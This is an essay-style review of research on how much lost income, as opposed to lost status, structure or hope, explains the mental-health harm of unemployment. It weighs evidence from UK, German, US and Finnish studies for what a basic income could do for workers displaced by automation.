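Researchers can try to split the effect of unemployment into a part that runs through lost income and a remainder. The technique is called mediation analysis. Thomson, Kopasker and colleagues (2022), in *To what extent does income explain the effect of unemployment*, applied it to 45,497 people aged 25 to 64 in the UK Household Longitudinal Study, which interviews the same households every year. They counted anyone who scored 4 or more on the GHQ-12 distress questionnaire as having a common mental health problem. Their method had five steps:

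1. They listed things that could affect both employment and mental health, such as education, family, housing, physical health and earlier distress. For anything that changes over time, they used the previous year's value.
2. From these they estimated each person's chance of being out of work, and gave more weight to people whose actual status was unlikely given their background. After weighting, the people with and without jobs looked alike on average, roughly as if a coin toss had decided who worked.
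3. They compared the two groups. Being out of work raised the share of people with mental health problems by 7.09 percentage points, from a base of about 18%. This is the total effect.
4. They repeated the weighting with current household income and poverty included, so that the groups now looked alike in money as well. A gap of 6.08 points remained. This is the direct effect, with the income path blocked.
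5. They attributed the difference of 1.01 points to income. As a share of the total effect, that is 1.01 / 7.09, or about 14%.

The margin of error on that share runs from 8% to 20%. Thomson and colleagues had expected income to explain more of the effect. Taken at face value, the result means that fully protecting unemployed people's incomes would prevent about a seventh of the short-term damage to mental health, which counts against Fryer's theory.

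A seventh is probably too low for many displaced workers, though. People who stopped working lost an average of £295 a month in household income, only about 19% of the average income in the sample, presumably because partners' wages and benefits covered some of the loss. A loss that small could not cause much harm. If a household lost three times as much and the harm from lost income also tripled, lost income would account for about 3 points of harm out of 9, or a third.

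The study also had no data on savings or debts, and it measured mental health in the same year, when some people could still have been living on their savings. The out-of-work group included parents at home and early retirees. When the researchers used the standard definition of unemployment, the total effect was considerably larger, but income still accounted for about 13% of it. That share was 18% for people over 40 and 8% for younger people, with wide margins of error.

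Thomson and colleagues point to a Finnish study that used similar methods and reached a very different answer. In 2017 Bijlsma and colleagues estimated that income accounted for 59% of the effect of unemployment on people's first prescription for antidepressants. The remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the studies could be real, since the countries have different welfare systems. A prescription also differs from a questionnaire score because people have to see a doctor to get one.

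Studies that ask people whether they are struggling financially have often found that money matters more. Ervasti and Venetoklis (2010) compared employed and unemployed Europeans and concluded that financial strain was the most important reason for the gap in wellbeing in most countries. In *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment*, McKee-Ryan and colleagues (2005) found that unemployed people's mental health was more strongly related to their resources for coping, including financial ones, than to their age or education.

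Studies of job loss can reach different results depending on whether they measure current income or felt financial strain. Two unemployed people may both receive £1,200 a month, but one owns a house and has savings while the other is behind on the rent. A study that measures only current income treats them as equally well off, so it counts the second person's money worries as part of the direct effect of unemployment, even though a secure income would relieve them. It does the same with worry about next year's income.

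Felt strain has the opposite problem, because someone who is depressed may see an ordinary bank balance as disastrous. Some of the apparent effect of money on mental health may therefore be the effect of mental health on how people see their money. Following the same people over time should reduce this problem. Tøge did this with European data in 2016 and found that felt strain accounted for only 19% of the effect of unemployment on people's ratings of their own health. Measures of actual income had no clear role.

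So estimates based on current income probably understate how much money could help, and those based on felt financial strain overstate it. For a household that lives on one wage, the true share may well be above a seventh. But of these studies that followed people over time, only the Finnish one found a share above half.

Things other than income also help people who remain unemployed. Paul and Moser found that support programmes reduced distress by 0.35 standard deviations among people who still had no job at the end.

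### The income that would make up for a lost job

Another approach is to ask how much money an unemployed person would need to be as satisfied with life as before. Economists have made this calculation since Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann published a study of German survey data in 1998. A simple version uses this equation:

Life satisfaction = a + b × ln(income) − c × U

U is 1 for an unemployed person and 0 for anyone else. The number c is how many points a person loses by being unemployed on an unchanged income. The number b measures how much satisfaction rises with income. Because the equation uses the logarithm of income, every doubling adds the same amount, 0.69 × b. To offset unemployment, income must rise by a multiple k for which the gain equals the loss:

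b × ln(k) = c, so k = e^(c/b)

Suppose that c is 0.5 points and b is 0.2, so that doubling someone's income adds 0.14 points. Then k is e^2.5, or about 12. A person who used to earn the average American private-sector wage of $5,700 a month would need about $69,000 a month to feel as satisfied without the job. Few people would believe that, and the answer changes wildly with small changes in the inputs:

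| Gain in life satisfaction from doubling income | Multiple needed if unemployment costs 0.5 points | Multiple needed if it costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | 148 | 22,026 |
| 0.14 points | 12 | 148 |
| 0.35 points | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.69 points | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The main problem is that surveys tend to underestimate b, the effect of income, because people misremember their income and it fluctuates from year to year in ways they may barely notice. A raise may also come with longer hours or a worse commute, which hides part of its benefit. Since b is in the denominator of an exponent, an estimate half its true size turns a multiple of 12 into 148. Studies of lottery wins avoid some of this bias because the wins change income by chance.

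The estimate of c may also be too high. Following the same people lets researchers remove the effect of a permanently gloomy temperament, but not the effect of a mental breakdown that makes someone unhappy and leads them to lose their job. If the survey records only current income, c also includes the fear of running out of money.

Even with perfect estimates of b and c, the calculation would extrapolate far beyond the data, because hardly anyone in these surveys sees their income rise twelvefold. Past some point, more money might add nothing, in which case no sum would make up for the lost job.

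The answer also assumes that life satisfaction is the right measure. In Knabe and colleagues' data, unemployed people's average mood was as good as that of employees, though their household income was less than a third as high. Judged by mood, they would need no compensation, which seems as hard to believe as $69,000 a month.

The calculation still shows that, unless surveys badly underestimate the effect of income, payments of the size that governments discuss would leave much of the fall in life satisfaction in place. It can't give a credible estimate of how much money would make up for the rest.

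### When other people are out of work too

In 2003 the economist Andrew Clark reported that unemployment hurt British people less when more people in their region or household were also out of work. The effect was clearest among men. Researchers have found the same pattern in several other countries, as identity theory predicts.

If this holds under mass automation, people who lose their jobs late would suffer less shame than those who lost them early. But mass unemployment could still do more damage in total. Suppose that at 5% unemployment, employed people rate their lives at 7.2 and unemployed people at 6.2, and that at 25% the figures are 6.8 and 6.4. The gap shrinks from 1 point to 0.4, partly because people with jobs now worry about losing them, but the average across everyone falls from 7.15 to 6.7.

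The evidence for the pattern is also mixed. McKee-Ryan and colleagues found that the unemployment rate made no difference to the link between unemployment and mental health. Gedikli and colleagues found a gap in wellbeing of about 0.2 SD both in countries with strong norms to work and in those with weak ones. But when they left out one very large study, the gap in the strong-norm countries rose to 1.25 SD, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

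Browning and Heinesen found the opposite pattern for deaths. Losing a job raised men's risk of dying more where local unemployment was high. Both findings could be right, because a man in a town with high unemployment may feel less ashamed of being out of work but also be less likely to find another job.

Job prospects seem to matter a lot. Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2025), in *Examining interindividual differences in unemployment-related changes in subjective well-being*, found that unemployment especially harmed the life satisfaction of people who didn't expect to find work again. In a recession, most people can hope that the jobs will come back. If machines have taken the jobs for good, people may lose that hope even as they feel less ashamed of being unemployed. A permanent income would address the financial side of poor prospects but wouldn't make anyone more likely to be hired.

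A more hopeful study, *Job Loss Due to COVID-19* (Arena, Collins and colleagues, 2024), followed Australians who lost their jobs in 2020, when the pandemic was an obvious reason and the government had temporarily raised unemployment benefits. The share with severe symptoms of depression fell from 17% to 9% within six months, and people who had found new jobs improved no more than those who hadn't. But only 39% of the 374 participants answered the second survey, and the study had no comparison group of people who had kept their jobs. All the participants had also signed up for a trial of a mental health app, and people who seek help at a low point often improve anyway.

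Clark's pattern also comes from ordinary variation in unemployment between regions and years, so it is a poor guide to a country where half of adults have no job. Marienthal came closer to that, and most of its families were resigned even though nearly all their neighbours were out of work too. They were also very poor, which a UBI might have changed. The more immediate problem for the United States in late 2026 is that anyone who loses a job to AI is surrounded by people who still have one, since unemployment is 4.0%.

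## Natural experiments that change income or status but not both

People who lose a job usually lose pay and status at the same time, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two in surveys that follow people into unemployment. This is sometimes possible in a natural experiment, a study that uses a rule, accident or reform that treats similar people differently, as if by chance. American states pay very different unemployment benefits, so people who are equally jobless have different incomes. When a German who has been out of work for years starts drawing a pension, their income hardly changes, but their status does, because nobody expects a pensioner to have a job.

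### Unemployment benefits that vary between places

Each American state sets a ceiling on its unemployment benefits and occasionally changes it. Cylus, Glymour and Avendano (*Health effects of unemployment benefit program generosity*, 2015) matched the ceilings for 1985 to 2008 with a long-running survey in which heads of households rate their own health. They controlled for permanent differences between states and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year, so the result comes from states whose benefits rose or fell relative to the others. Unemployed men were 7.9 percentage points more likely to report poor health, but the gap was smaller where benefits were more generous. They calculate that a 63% increase in benefits would close the gap.

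That figure is uncertain. On their estimate, a 10% increase in benefits narrows the gap by about 1.2 points, so closing it would take an increase of a little over 60%. But the margin of error on the 1.2 runs from roughly 0.5 to 2.0, so the necessary increase could be as low as 40% or as high as 150%. The calculation also assumes that each further 10% increase narrows the gap as much as the first.

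*Quantifying the Benefits of Social Insurance* (Kuka, 2018) also used changes in state rules. More generous benefits improved people's ratings of their own health, especially when unemployment was high. They also led more people to have health insurance and use it. Some of the effect may therefore be specific to the United States, where people often lose their health insurance along with their job. A UBI might improve health less in a country with public health care.

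Generous benefits also seem to prevent suicides. The review *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* reports that Cylus and colleagues compared American states between 1968 and 2008 and found that suicides rose less with unemployment where benefits were higher, for both sexes and across age groups. Another review, *The Role of Unemployment, Financial Hardship, and Economic Recession on Suicidal Behaviors*, describes a systematic search that found only six studies of this kind. On the whole, they linked government support for unemployed people to fewer suicides.

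These studies compare whole states or countries, so they can't show that the people who survived were the ones receiving benefits. Generous benefits may also reassure people who are afraid of losing their jobs, and generous states may spend more on mental health care. Other kinds of support besides cash also seem to work. Reeves and colleagues studied 24 European countries and found that male suicide rose less with unemployment where governments spent more on programmes that help people find work, according to *The Impact of Economic Recessions on Depression, Anxiety, and Trauma-Related Disorders*.

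The contrast between the United States and Europe is starker. Riumallo-Herl and colleagues followed workers aged 50 to 64 in the United States and 13 European countries from 2006 to 2010. When a firm closed unexpectedly, depression scores rose by about 28% among the Americans who lost their jobs and by 7.5% among the Europeans. Americans and Europeans differ in many ways besides their benefits, including their attitudes to work, so the gap alone is weak evidence that benefits made the difference. More persuasively, Chan and colleagues point out that wealth protected Americans from depression after a job loss but made no difference in Europe. If the Americans had suffered only because they felt more ashamed, the rich should have suffered about as much as the poor. Riumallo-Herl's explanation, in *Stronger welfare policies meant that older workers who lost their jobs*, is that European benefits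 spared people from having to live on their wealth.

The American estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 9% to 48%, and other researchers have reached different results with older rounds of the same survey. According to *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, Salm found no link between business closures and depressive symptoms from 1994 to 2002, while Gallo and colleagues found more symptoms after involuntary job loss. The job market was much better in those years than in 2009, which may partly explain why Salm found no link.

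Other studies suggest that wealth reduces the harm of losing a job, though not for everyone. *Wealth and depression* (Ettman, Adam and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 32 studies that followed people over time, and half of them linked greater wealth to less depression. One of the four that looked at job loss covered about 8,000 American adults and found that wealth predicted later depression among white people but not among Black people.

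### Benefits that matched or exceeded the old wage

In the spring and early summer of 2020, the US government added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and many low-paid workers received more in benefits than they had earned at work. No other large group of displaced workers has come as close to full income replacement.

*COVID-19 employment shocks and safety net expansion* (Schneider, Harknett and Gailliot, 2024) uses surveys of 15,219 hourly workers from 136 large service companies, mostly shops and restaurants, taken while the supplement was in force and again after it lapsed. It compares people who had lost their jobs with people still working for the same company. Only 27% of those laid off or furloughed had received any benefits by the time of the survey. Among applicants, the share ranged from 78% in Minnesota to 17% in Oklahoma. Much of that difference came from how quickly state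 offices processed claims, so whether a worker had received the money yet was partly luck.

The table shows how people without jobs differed from those still employed. Higher scores are worse on all four scales, and an asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Benefit compared with former pay | Distress (0 to 24) | Unhappiness (1 to 3) | Poor sleep (1 to 4) | Poor health (1 to 5) |
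|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | +0.20 | +0.02 | −0.19* | −0.11 |
| About the same | +0.71 | −0.03 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Less | +1.06* | +0.14* | +0.12* | +0.09 |
| No benefit | +1.54* | +0.30* | +0.29* | +0.19* |

People whose benefits at least matched their old pay looked much like people who still had jobs. This supports Fryer's view that unemployment hurts people mainly through poverty and insecurity. If Jahoda was right about the latent benefits of work, most of the harm should have remained even when income was replaced.

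The finding on distress is less well supported than the others. Schneider and colleagues write that benefits fully protected people from distress. But in their results, recipients as a whole scored 0.95 points worse than employees, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Even recipients whose old pay was fully replaced scored 0.71 points worse. That difference can't be distinguished from zero, but this may be because there were too few of these recipients.

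Several features of 2020 also made it easier than usual to be out of work on full pay. The people who kept their jobs were serving customers in an epidemic, which presumably made them a less happy comparison group. Unemployment reached almost 15% in April for an obvious reason, so losing a job carried little shame. Many people expected to be called back. And because the supplement was a flat sum, most of those who received more than their old pay had been in badly paid jobs, which they may not have missed much.

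The survey asked people how happy they were "these days" but not how satisfied they were with their lives, the measure that unemployment usually lowers most. It also recruited participants through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The researchers weighted the sample to match service workers by age, sex and ethnicity, but this can't correct for every difference between people who click on an advertisement about their employer and people who don't.

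After the supplement lapsed, recipients fell further behind employees on sleep, distress and health. The smaller payments are an obvious explanation, but by the autumn people had also been out of work for longer, and some had probably given up hope of returning. The results suggest that money can prevent most of the short-term harm when losing a job is temporary and carries no shame, but someone whom AI replaces in 2026 can't count on either condition.

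### Why benefits may save lives without making people satisfied

European researchers have compared countries to see whether generous benefits also protect unemployed people's life satisfaction. Wulfgramm found that unemployment lowered life satisfaction less where benefits were more generous, while Eichhorn found no such effect. Schneider and colleagues criticise this kind of research because countries with generous benefits also differ in other ways, and because it does not separate the effect of losing a job from the problems that led some people to lose one. With only a few dozen European countries to compare, two or three unusual ones could also change the result.

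Even if Eichhorn is right, benefits could still prevent suicides. Suppose 100,000 people lose their jobs, leading to 20 additional suicides among them. A benefit that prevented half of those deaths would save ten lives without visibly changing the group's average life satisfaction. The number of suicides may depend on a small number of emergencies, such as evictions or unpayable debts, which a modest sum can sometimes prevent.

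Money probably improves people's ratings of their health because it buys medicine and better food, and because people sleep better when they aren't worrying about the rent. It may have less effect on life satisfaction. An unemployed accountant who thinks accountants should be working in accountancy may be grateful for a bigger benefit and still report the same life satisfaction.

Money may also do more to keep people's mental health from worsening than to improve it. *Preventing depression in high-income countries* lists a Belgian study by Lorant and colleagues, who followed about 11,900 adults in the 1990s. People became more depressed when they fell into poverty or financial strain, but a rise in income made no difference. If this holds generally, a UBI of $1,000 a month could prevent much of the worst harm from displacement and still leave most displaced workers nearly as dissatisfied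 as they would be without it. Supporters and critics could then both cite good studies by focusing on different outcomes.

### Pensions for people already out of work

Hetschko and colleagues tested identity theory's prediction that unemployed people become more satisfied when they retire. They used data from annual interviews with the same Germans from 1984 to 2009. They followed 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years before retiring and about 2,100 who had worked until they retired. None of them planned to go back to work.

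The unemployed group's average life satisfaction rose from 6.1 to 6.5 out of 10 in the year they became pensioners, while that of people who retired from a job stayed at 7.2. The unemployed group's household income, adjusted for family size, rose by only 6%, and their days presumably looked much the same as before. After allowing for changes in income, health and family, the gain was still about 0.3 points. For comparison, getting married raises life satisfaction by about 0.2 points, according to the researchers' summary on VoxEU.

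About 43% of the unemployed group became more satisfied and 27% became less satisfied. Women who had been unemployed only once gained almost nothing. About 22% of the unemployed group gained more than a point, and their starting score averaged only 4.3. Part of their improvement is probably a statistical artefact, since people who report a very bad year tend to report a better one next time whether or not they retire. That can't explain the average gain for the whole group, because the researchers did not select its members for having had a bad year.

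A separate analysis covered 258 people who were still working three years before they retired but became unemployed in between. Their satisfaction averaged 6.3 in their last year at work and 6.6 as pensioners, so unemployment seems to have had no lasting effect on it. They were less satisfied than other pensioners, but that had already been true when they had jobs.

Hetschko and colleagues conclude that breaking the norm to work is "solely responsible" for the lasting damage from unemployment, because retirement gave these people no new routine or company. This goes too far, since retirement also ended their job applications and appointments at the employment office. Men who had been actively looking for work gained almost 0.7 points, according to the summary on VoxEU. They may have felt the norm more strongly than others, or just been relieved that employers were no longer rejecting them.

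A pension is also permanent. Recipients' income barely changed, but they could no longer lose it for missing an appointment or failing to apply for enough jobs. The end of the insecurity that Fryer emphasizes can therefore also explain the improvement. That makes the German result more encouraging for UBI, which would also be permanent and come without appointments. Unlike retirement, however, receiving a UBI would not mean that society no longer expected a 45-year-old to work.

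Researchers have since found the same pattern across Europe. Ponomarenko, Leist and Chauvel (2019), in *Increases in wellbeing in the transition to retirement for the unemployed*, studied 2,163 people in 12 countries who retired between interviews about five years apart. Life satisfaction rose by 0.36 points more among those who had been unemployed than among those who retired from a job. The gain was 0.42 among people who had lost their jobs involuntarily and close to zero among those who had resigned or agreed to leave. Homemakers and people too ill to work had no clear gain. This is roughly what identity theory would predict, because they already had an accepted reason for not working.

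Ponomarenko and colleagues found no gain in Sweden, Belgium or Poland, but the whole sample contained only 212 unemployed people, or about 18 per country, which is too few to support a theory about national cultures. Unemployed people were 0.8 points less satisfied than similar people with jobs before retirement, and still 0.5 points less satisfied afterwards. Another European study, which Chan and colleagues cite, found that depression fell by 23% when people passed their country's early retirement age, although government payments and social activities did not increase significantly.

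### A job title without the job

Furloughed workers in 2020 were in the opposite position to these pensioners. They were of working age and officially still had a job, but had no work to do.

Schneider and colleagues cite studies from Britain and Sweden in which people who lost their jobs permanently during the pandemic had worse mental health afterwards, while those on temporary furlough did not. In Canada, people laid off in the first weeks of the pandemic were less distressed than those who kept working, and some described the layoff in interviews as a "forced vacation". By May 2020, they were no longer less distressed than those still working.

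Furlough took away people's timetable, colleagues and tasks. By Jahoda's theory, they should have suffered, although perhaps not within a few weeks. But workers on European furlough schemes kept most of their wages as well as their job titles, and most of the Canadians expected to return to their jobs soon. A survey of 2,000 Americans later in 2020 found more depression and anger among both laid-off and furloughed workers than among those still working. American employers generally stopped paying the people they furloughed, so keeping a job title without the wage may not protect people much.

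The prospect of going back to work may well have mattered most. A government could pay employers to keep displaced workers on the payroll, but if a machine now did the work, everyone would know that their employers would not call them back.

### People who could afford to stop working

Lottery winners show what workers do when they have enough money to consider quitting. Chan and colleagues report that 85% to 89% of winners in several American and Swedish studies kept working. Those who saw work as central to their identity, or had rewarding jobs, were the most likely to stay. Many of the Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave or reduce their hours.

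Chan and colleagues take this as evidence that work has value beyond the wage. But the average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000 in 2026 dollars, which would pay about $1,300 a month if invested at 4%. Most people couldn't live on that, so many of these winners may have kept working because they needed the money. In one of the American studies, the average prize was $7.2 million, and the winners who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million. This is better evidence, although a few huge jackpots could have raised these averages.

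Lottery studies are limited as evidence about displaced workers mainly because the winners had jobs they could keep. Their choices suggest that most people prefer money and a job to money alone, but they are weak evidence of how unhappy people would be if they lost their jobs and still had the money.

Retired people provide better evidence on this question, and most of them are doing well. More than 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives, according to reviews that Chan and colleagues cite. One study followed people through retirement and found little change in wellbeing for about 70% of them, a dip followed by a recovery for 25%, and steady improvement for 5%. It found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently, but it included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring.

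Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they had no choice about retiring, usually because of poor health, a layoff or a relative who needed care. They report worse physical and mental wellbeing than people who wanted to retire, even after researchers allow for differences in health and income. Similarly, in one study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse adjusted than those who had to work for the money but would rather have been at home. Chan and colleagues conclude that having a choice matters more than having a job.

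That conclusion calls for caution, because unhappy people may be more inclined to remember their retirement as forced. Many of the unemployed people in Hetschko and colleagues' study also had no choice about when they retired, since Germany required people on means-tested benefits to take a pension as soon as they qualified for one. On average, they became more satisfied anyway. However, the study left out anyone who still hoped to return to work, and being forced out of a job one wanted may be very different from being forced out of unemployment.

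If choice does matter, a UBI could help by making more job losses voluntary, apart from any compensation it provides afterwards. Suppose an employer plans to automate a third of its jobs. With a secure income, some employees who were tired of the work might volunteer to leave. The remaining jobs could then go to people who would miss them more, and the employer would dismiss fewer people who wanted to stay. This would work only if the payment was large enough for someone to quit on and some jobs remained.

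### What retirement does to health

Leaving work can damage people's health even when they don't mind leaving. Chan and colleagues cite research that compared countries with different pension rules and found that early retirement weakened memory and other mental abilities. Later studies in the United States and Britain confirmed this. Retirement also slightly reduces people's sense of purpose on average, but often increases it for those who had physically demanding jobs with little freedom.

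In a more worrying case, an Austrian reform let older workers in some regions leave work up to three years earlier than workers elsewhere, with benefits to support them until they drew a pension. Kuhn and colleagues found that men who left earlier were more likely to die prematurely, but found no clear effect on women. The men had an income and a respectable reason not to work, so neither poverty nor shame is an obvious explanation. Perhaps they drank and smoked more once they no longer had work to get up for.

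*Dying to Work*, Packham and Ahammer's study of younger as well as older workers in the same country, found a similar split between the sexes. It examined a rule that gave some unemployed people in Upper Austria nine extra weeks of benefits. Eligible women filled fewer prescriptions for opioids and antidepressants and were less likely to claim disability benefits. Eligible men were more likely to have heart trouble and to later retire because of disability. The extra weeks of benefits also kept people out of work longer, so the study can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of more time without a job.

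These results seem to conflict with the German survey, in which unemployed men became more satisfied once they had a pension. Both could be true, since a man may be happier in an inactive retirement even as his heart health declines. Satisfaction surveys alone would therefore make early retirement for displaced workers look better than it is.

Small amounts of activity may reduce the damage. Chan and colleagues cite studies of older volunteers who benefited from as little as one hour a week, with further gains beyond two hours. Healthier people find it easier to volunteer, which probably inflates some of these results. But if even half the effect is real, replacing what a job provides might take much less than 40 hours a week.

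### State jobs in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies have long shared their oil wealth with citizens partly by giving them government jobs. In 2001, most of these countries employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees do, according to Chan and colleagues. Many young Gulf citizens would rather stay unemployed until a government job opens up than take a private one.

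These government jobs pay more than private ones, are more secure and demand less work, so we can't tell from the surveys whether the people who hold them value the work or the terms. We therefore can't conclude that people would still want a job if the state sent them the money instead. To test that, a state would have to give half of its citizens the same income without a job, and no Gulf state has done this. The preference for waiting does show that some people will put up with the shame of unemployment, at least for a while, if they expect a good enough job afterwards.

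After the oil price fell in 2014, Gulf governments tried to move citizens into private employment and cut subsidies on necessities. Citizens used to public-sector pay were reluctant to accept less, and the authorities often repressed people who objected to the cuts. Anyone who expects to live on state payments for decades has reason to worry that the state might cut them and repress those who object, whether or not the payments come with a job.

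### How far the evidence supports the verdict on UBI

The review by Chan and colleagues is, as far as they know, the first to compare all these groups. They work at Google DeepMind but write that the views are their own. They conclude that UBI falls well short of what people would need in an automated economy, because it would not supply the latent benefits of work or remove the norm to work, and people might come to depend on whoever paid it.

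The argument about the norm has the best evidence, mainly because unemployed people became more satisfied when they retired in both the German and the European data. The argument about latent benefits is weaker than the review's conclusion suggests. Chan and colleagues themselves cite European studies in which unemployed people saw their friends about as often as employed people did. When unemployed people gave up clubs and expensive outings, lack of money was a large part of the reason. An Australian study of unemployed people found that financial strain predicted their wellbeing better than any of the latent benefits, though status, time structure and shared purpose also mattered. A payment would therefore restore some of the benefits that Chan and colleagues say it can't.

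The review's evidence for the danger of dependence comes from the Gulf states and from people who depend on a spouse. For example, women who divorce after 50 have an average fall of 45% in their standard of living, compared with 21% for men. The comparison with UBI is loose. A spouse can leave suddenly, but a government would normally have to change the law to end a UBI, and millions of voters would be receiving it. On the other hand, a divorced woman may be able to find a job, which might no longer be possible for people whose work machines have taken over.

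Chan and colleagues also left out studies of basic income, explaining that the participants generally still need to work and that these studies already get plenty of attention in debates about AI. The first reason is fair, since someone who receives a modest payment for a few years is not living in a world without work. But leaving these studies out means that they infer their verdict on UBI from people who never received it. The review supports the claim that money alone would leave some of the harm in place. It doesn't estimate how much, so calling UBI "highly insufficient" is a judgement rather than a finding. Chan and colleagues also used their judgement in choosing studies, since they searched the literature in several rounds instead of following a fixed protocol.

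No group in the review consists of working-age people who lost their jobs involuntarily and then received a permanent, unconditional income. The unemployed Germans who became pensioners are the nearest match, and on average they felt better. But they were about 60, and they were also allowed to stop looking for work.

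## Randomised trials of regular cash payments

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who receives a payment. The people who get it should then be much like the people who don't, so a large difference that appears later is probably due to the money. This is a stronger design than comparing American states or following unemployed Germans into retirement, but a trial pays only a few people for a few years.

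### Finland's payments to unemployed people

Finland's trial had the participants most like displaced workers. In 2017 and 2018, the social insurance agency Kela paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58, without conditions or a means test, according to its *Basic income experiment* (2020). Kela picked them at random from everyone who had received one of its unemployment benefits in November 2016, and the rest became the control group, The Nomad Today reported. Because people did not apply to take part, the sample was not limited to those keen on basic income.

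The payment was about as large as the basic unemployment benefit after tax, so people who stayed out of work were hardly any richer than before. But they no longer had to meet an employment office's requirements to get the money, and they could keep it if they found a job. The trial is therefore better evidence about removing conditions than about raising incomes.

Recipients worked an average of 78 days between November 2017 and October 2018, six more than the control group, according to Finland Toolbox's *Finland's Basic Income Experiment 2017–2018*. Even that small gain may not be due to the payment. In 2018 the government introduced an "activation model", which put more pressure on people claiming ordinary benefits to work or train. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health (2020) warned that this made the result hard to interpret, as did VATT, the economic research institute that did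 the analysis, in *Results of the basic income experiment*. A later study by Verho and colleagues found no effect on employment. Unconditional money doesn't seem to have stopped unemployed Finns from looking for work, but letting them keep it once employed didn't get many more of them into jobs.

The results for wellbeing look better. In phone interviews just before the payments ended, recipients reported more satisfaction with their lives and more trust in other people and in institutions than the control group did. They were also more confident about their finances, their job prospects and their influence over their own lives, scoring 3.2 out of 5 against the control group's 2.9, The Nomad Today reported. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, health and other characteristics.

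But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered the survey, and differences in who answered could make recipients look happier even if the payment had no effect. For example, half of each group might rate their lives at 7.5 and the other half at 5.5. If 40% of the happier recipients answered but only 22% of the less happy ones, while everyone in the control group was equally likely to answer, recipients would appear about 0.3 points happier. Minna Ylikännö of Kela said the researchers could not be certain that basic income had caused the better wellbeing, though she noted that trials elsewhere had similar results, according to The Nomad Today.

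If the improvement is real, it supports one reading of the German pension studies, that unemployed people felt better partly because they no longer had to apply for jobs. The Finns had no extra money and were still of working age, so relief from the employment office's requirements is an obvious explanation.

### Germany: large gains for people with jobs

In August 2020, Mein Grundeinkommen, a German charity that supports basic income, and the research institute DIW Berlin invited people to apply for a trial of €1,200 a month for three years. More than two million people applied. According to *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025, updated March 2026), the researchers kept only applicants aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and had a net income between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. They sorted those who had completed a first survey into groups of 32 similar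 people and drew two recipients from each group. With one extra recipient added at the end, the trial had 107 recipients and 1,580 controls.

The tax-free payments ran from 2021 to 2024 and raised recipients' incomes by 46% to 110%. Everyone answered online surveys every six months, and again 6 and 18 months after the last payment. The table shows changes since the first survey, in standard deviations. The effect is the recipients' change minus the controls' change.

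| Outcome | Recipients' change | Controls' change | Effect during the payments | Effect 18 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | +0.32 | +0.02 | 0.306 | 0.278 |
| Purpose in life | +0.12 | −0.13 | 0.250 | 0.314 |
| Life satisfaction, overall and by area | +0.31 | −0.11 | 0.426 | 0.336 |
| Life satisfaction, overall question only | +0.28 | −0.08 | 0.351 | 0.281 |
| Satisfaction with income | +0.54 | −0.01 | 0.551 | 0.125 (could be chance) |
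| Satisfaction with work | −0.05 | −0.19 | 0.143 (could be chance) | 0.217 (could be chance) |
| Mental health, purpose and life satisfaction combined | +0.31 | −0.07 | 0.379 | 0.362 |

These are large effects for a cash payment. Bohmann and colleagues cite a review of trials in poorer countries, where cash improved mental health by an average of 0.07 SD and life satisfaction by 0.13 SD. They also cite a Swedish study in which every $100,000 of lottery winnings raised long-term life satisfaction by 0.034 SD. The German payments totalled €43,200 per person, which at the Swedish rate would have raised life satisfaction by less than 0.02 SD. A result so far out of line with earlier research deserves some suspicion, though a monthly income may well help people more than a lump sum they have to manage.

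There were only 107 recipients, so the estimates are also imprecise. The true gain in mental health could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.45 standard deviations.

The gain in sense of purpose is the least certain of the main results, which is unfortunate because purpose is one of the things money is supposed to be unable to replace. Recipients happened to start the trial with a lower sense of purpose than the controls. Without adjusting for this, the gain is only 0.122 SD and could be due to chance. Even with the adjustment, more than half of the gain comes from a decline among the controls.

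Recipients saved about €455 a month more than the control group and gave away about €90 a month more. They also spent more on travel and leisure, saw their friends for 1.3 hours more a week and felt more in control of their lives. In written accounts at the end, 72% mentioned greater financial security and only 8% said the money had made no difference. As recipients got used to the money, its effect on their satisfaction with income halved, from 0.68 SD after six months to 0.35 SD at the end. Their satisfaction with work only began to improve after a year and a half.

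Because the gains persisted after the payments ended, Bohmann and colleagues conclude that temporary payments can do lasting good. But the average recipient, saving an extra €455 a month, would have built up about €16,000 by the end of the trial. Many presumably still had that money to fall back on 18 months later. Displaced workers who had to live on the payment could not save a third of it.

#### Whether the answers are reliable

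All the wellbeing results are self-reported. Participants knew that the trial was about basic income, and about half already supported the idea, so some recipients may have exaggerated how well they felt to help the cause. Bohmann and colleagues reply that recipients' reports about their jobs matched social security records, and that recipients were no more supportive of basic income at the end than the control group. The first check is only mildly reassuring, since it is easier to exaggerate one's mood than to misreport having a job.

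Any misery the controls felt at missing out on €43,200 can't explain the result for mental health, since their mental health barely changed. Their life satisfaction did fall, but by a similar amount to that of comparable people in a national survey.

The researchers had hoped to measure stress through the hormone cortisol in participants' hair, but too few people provided usable samples. They registered wellbeing in advance as a group of outcomes but did not specify the survey questions. They then used every wellbeing question from the first survey, so they had little room to pick the ones that gave the best results.

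#### Effects on work

*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found that recipients were about as likely to be in work as the controls, with an estimated effect on employment of −0.3 percentage points and a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Recipients reported working about 1.3 hours a week less, and some seem to have switched from full-time to part-time jobs, but both changes could be due to chance. Bernhard and colleagues estimate that the government lost about €94 a month in revenue for each recipient, or roughly 8% of the payment, though the margin of error includes zero.

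Recipients applied for fewer jobs than the control group and spent less time looking, although the researchers had expected the money to encourage people to change jobs. Perhaps the payments made a raise less urgent.

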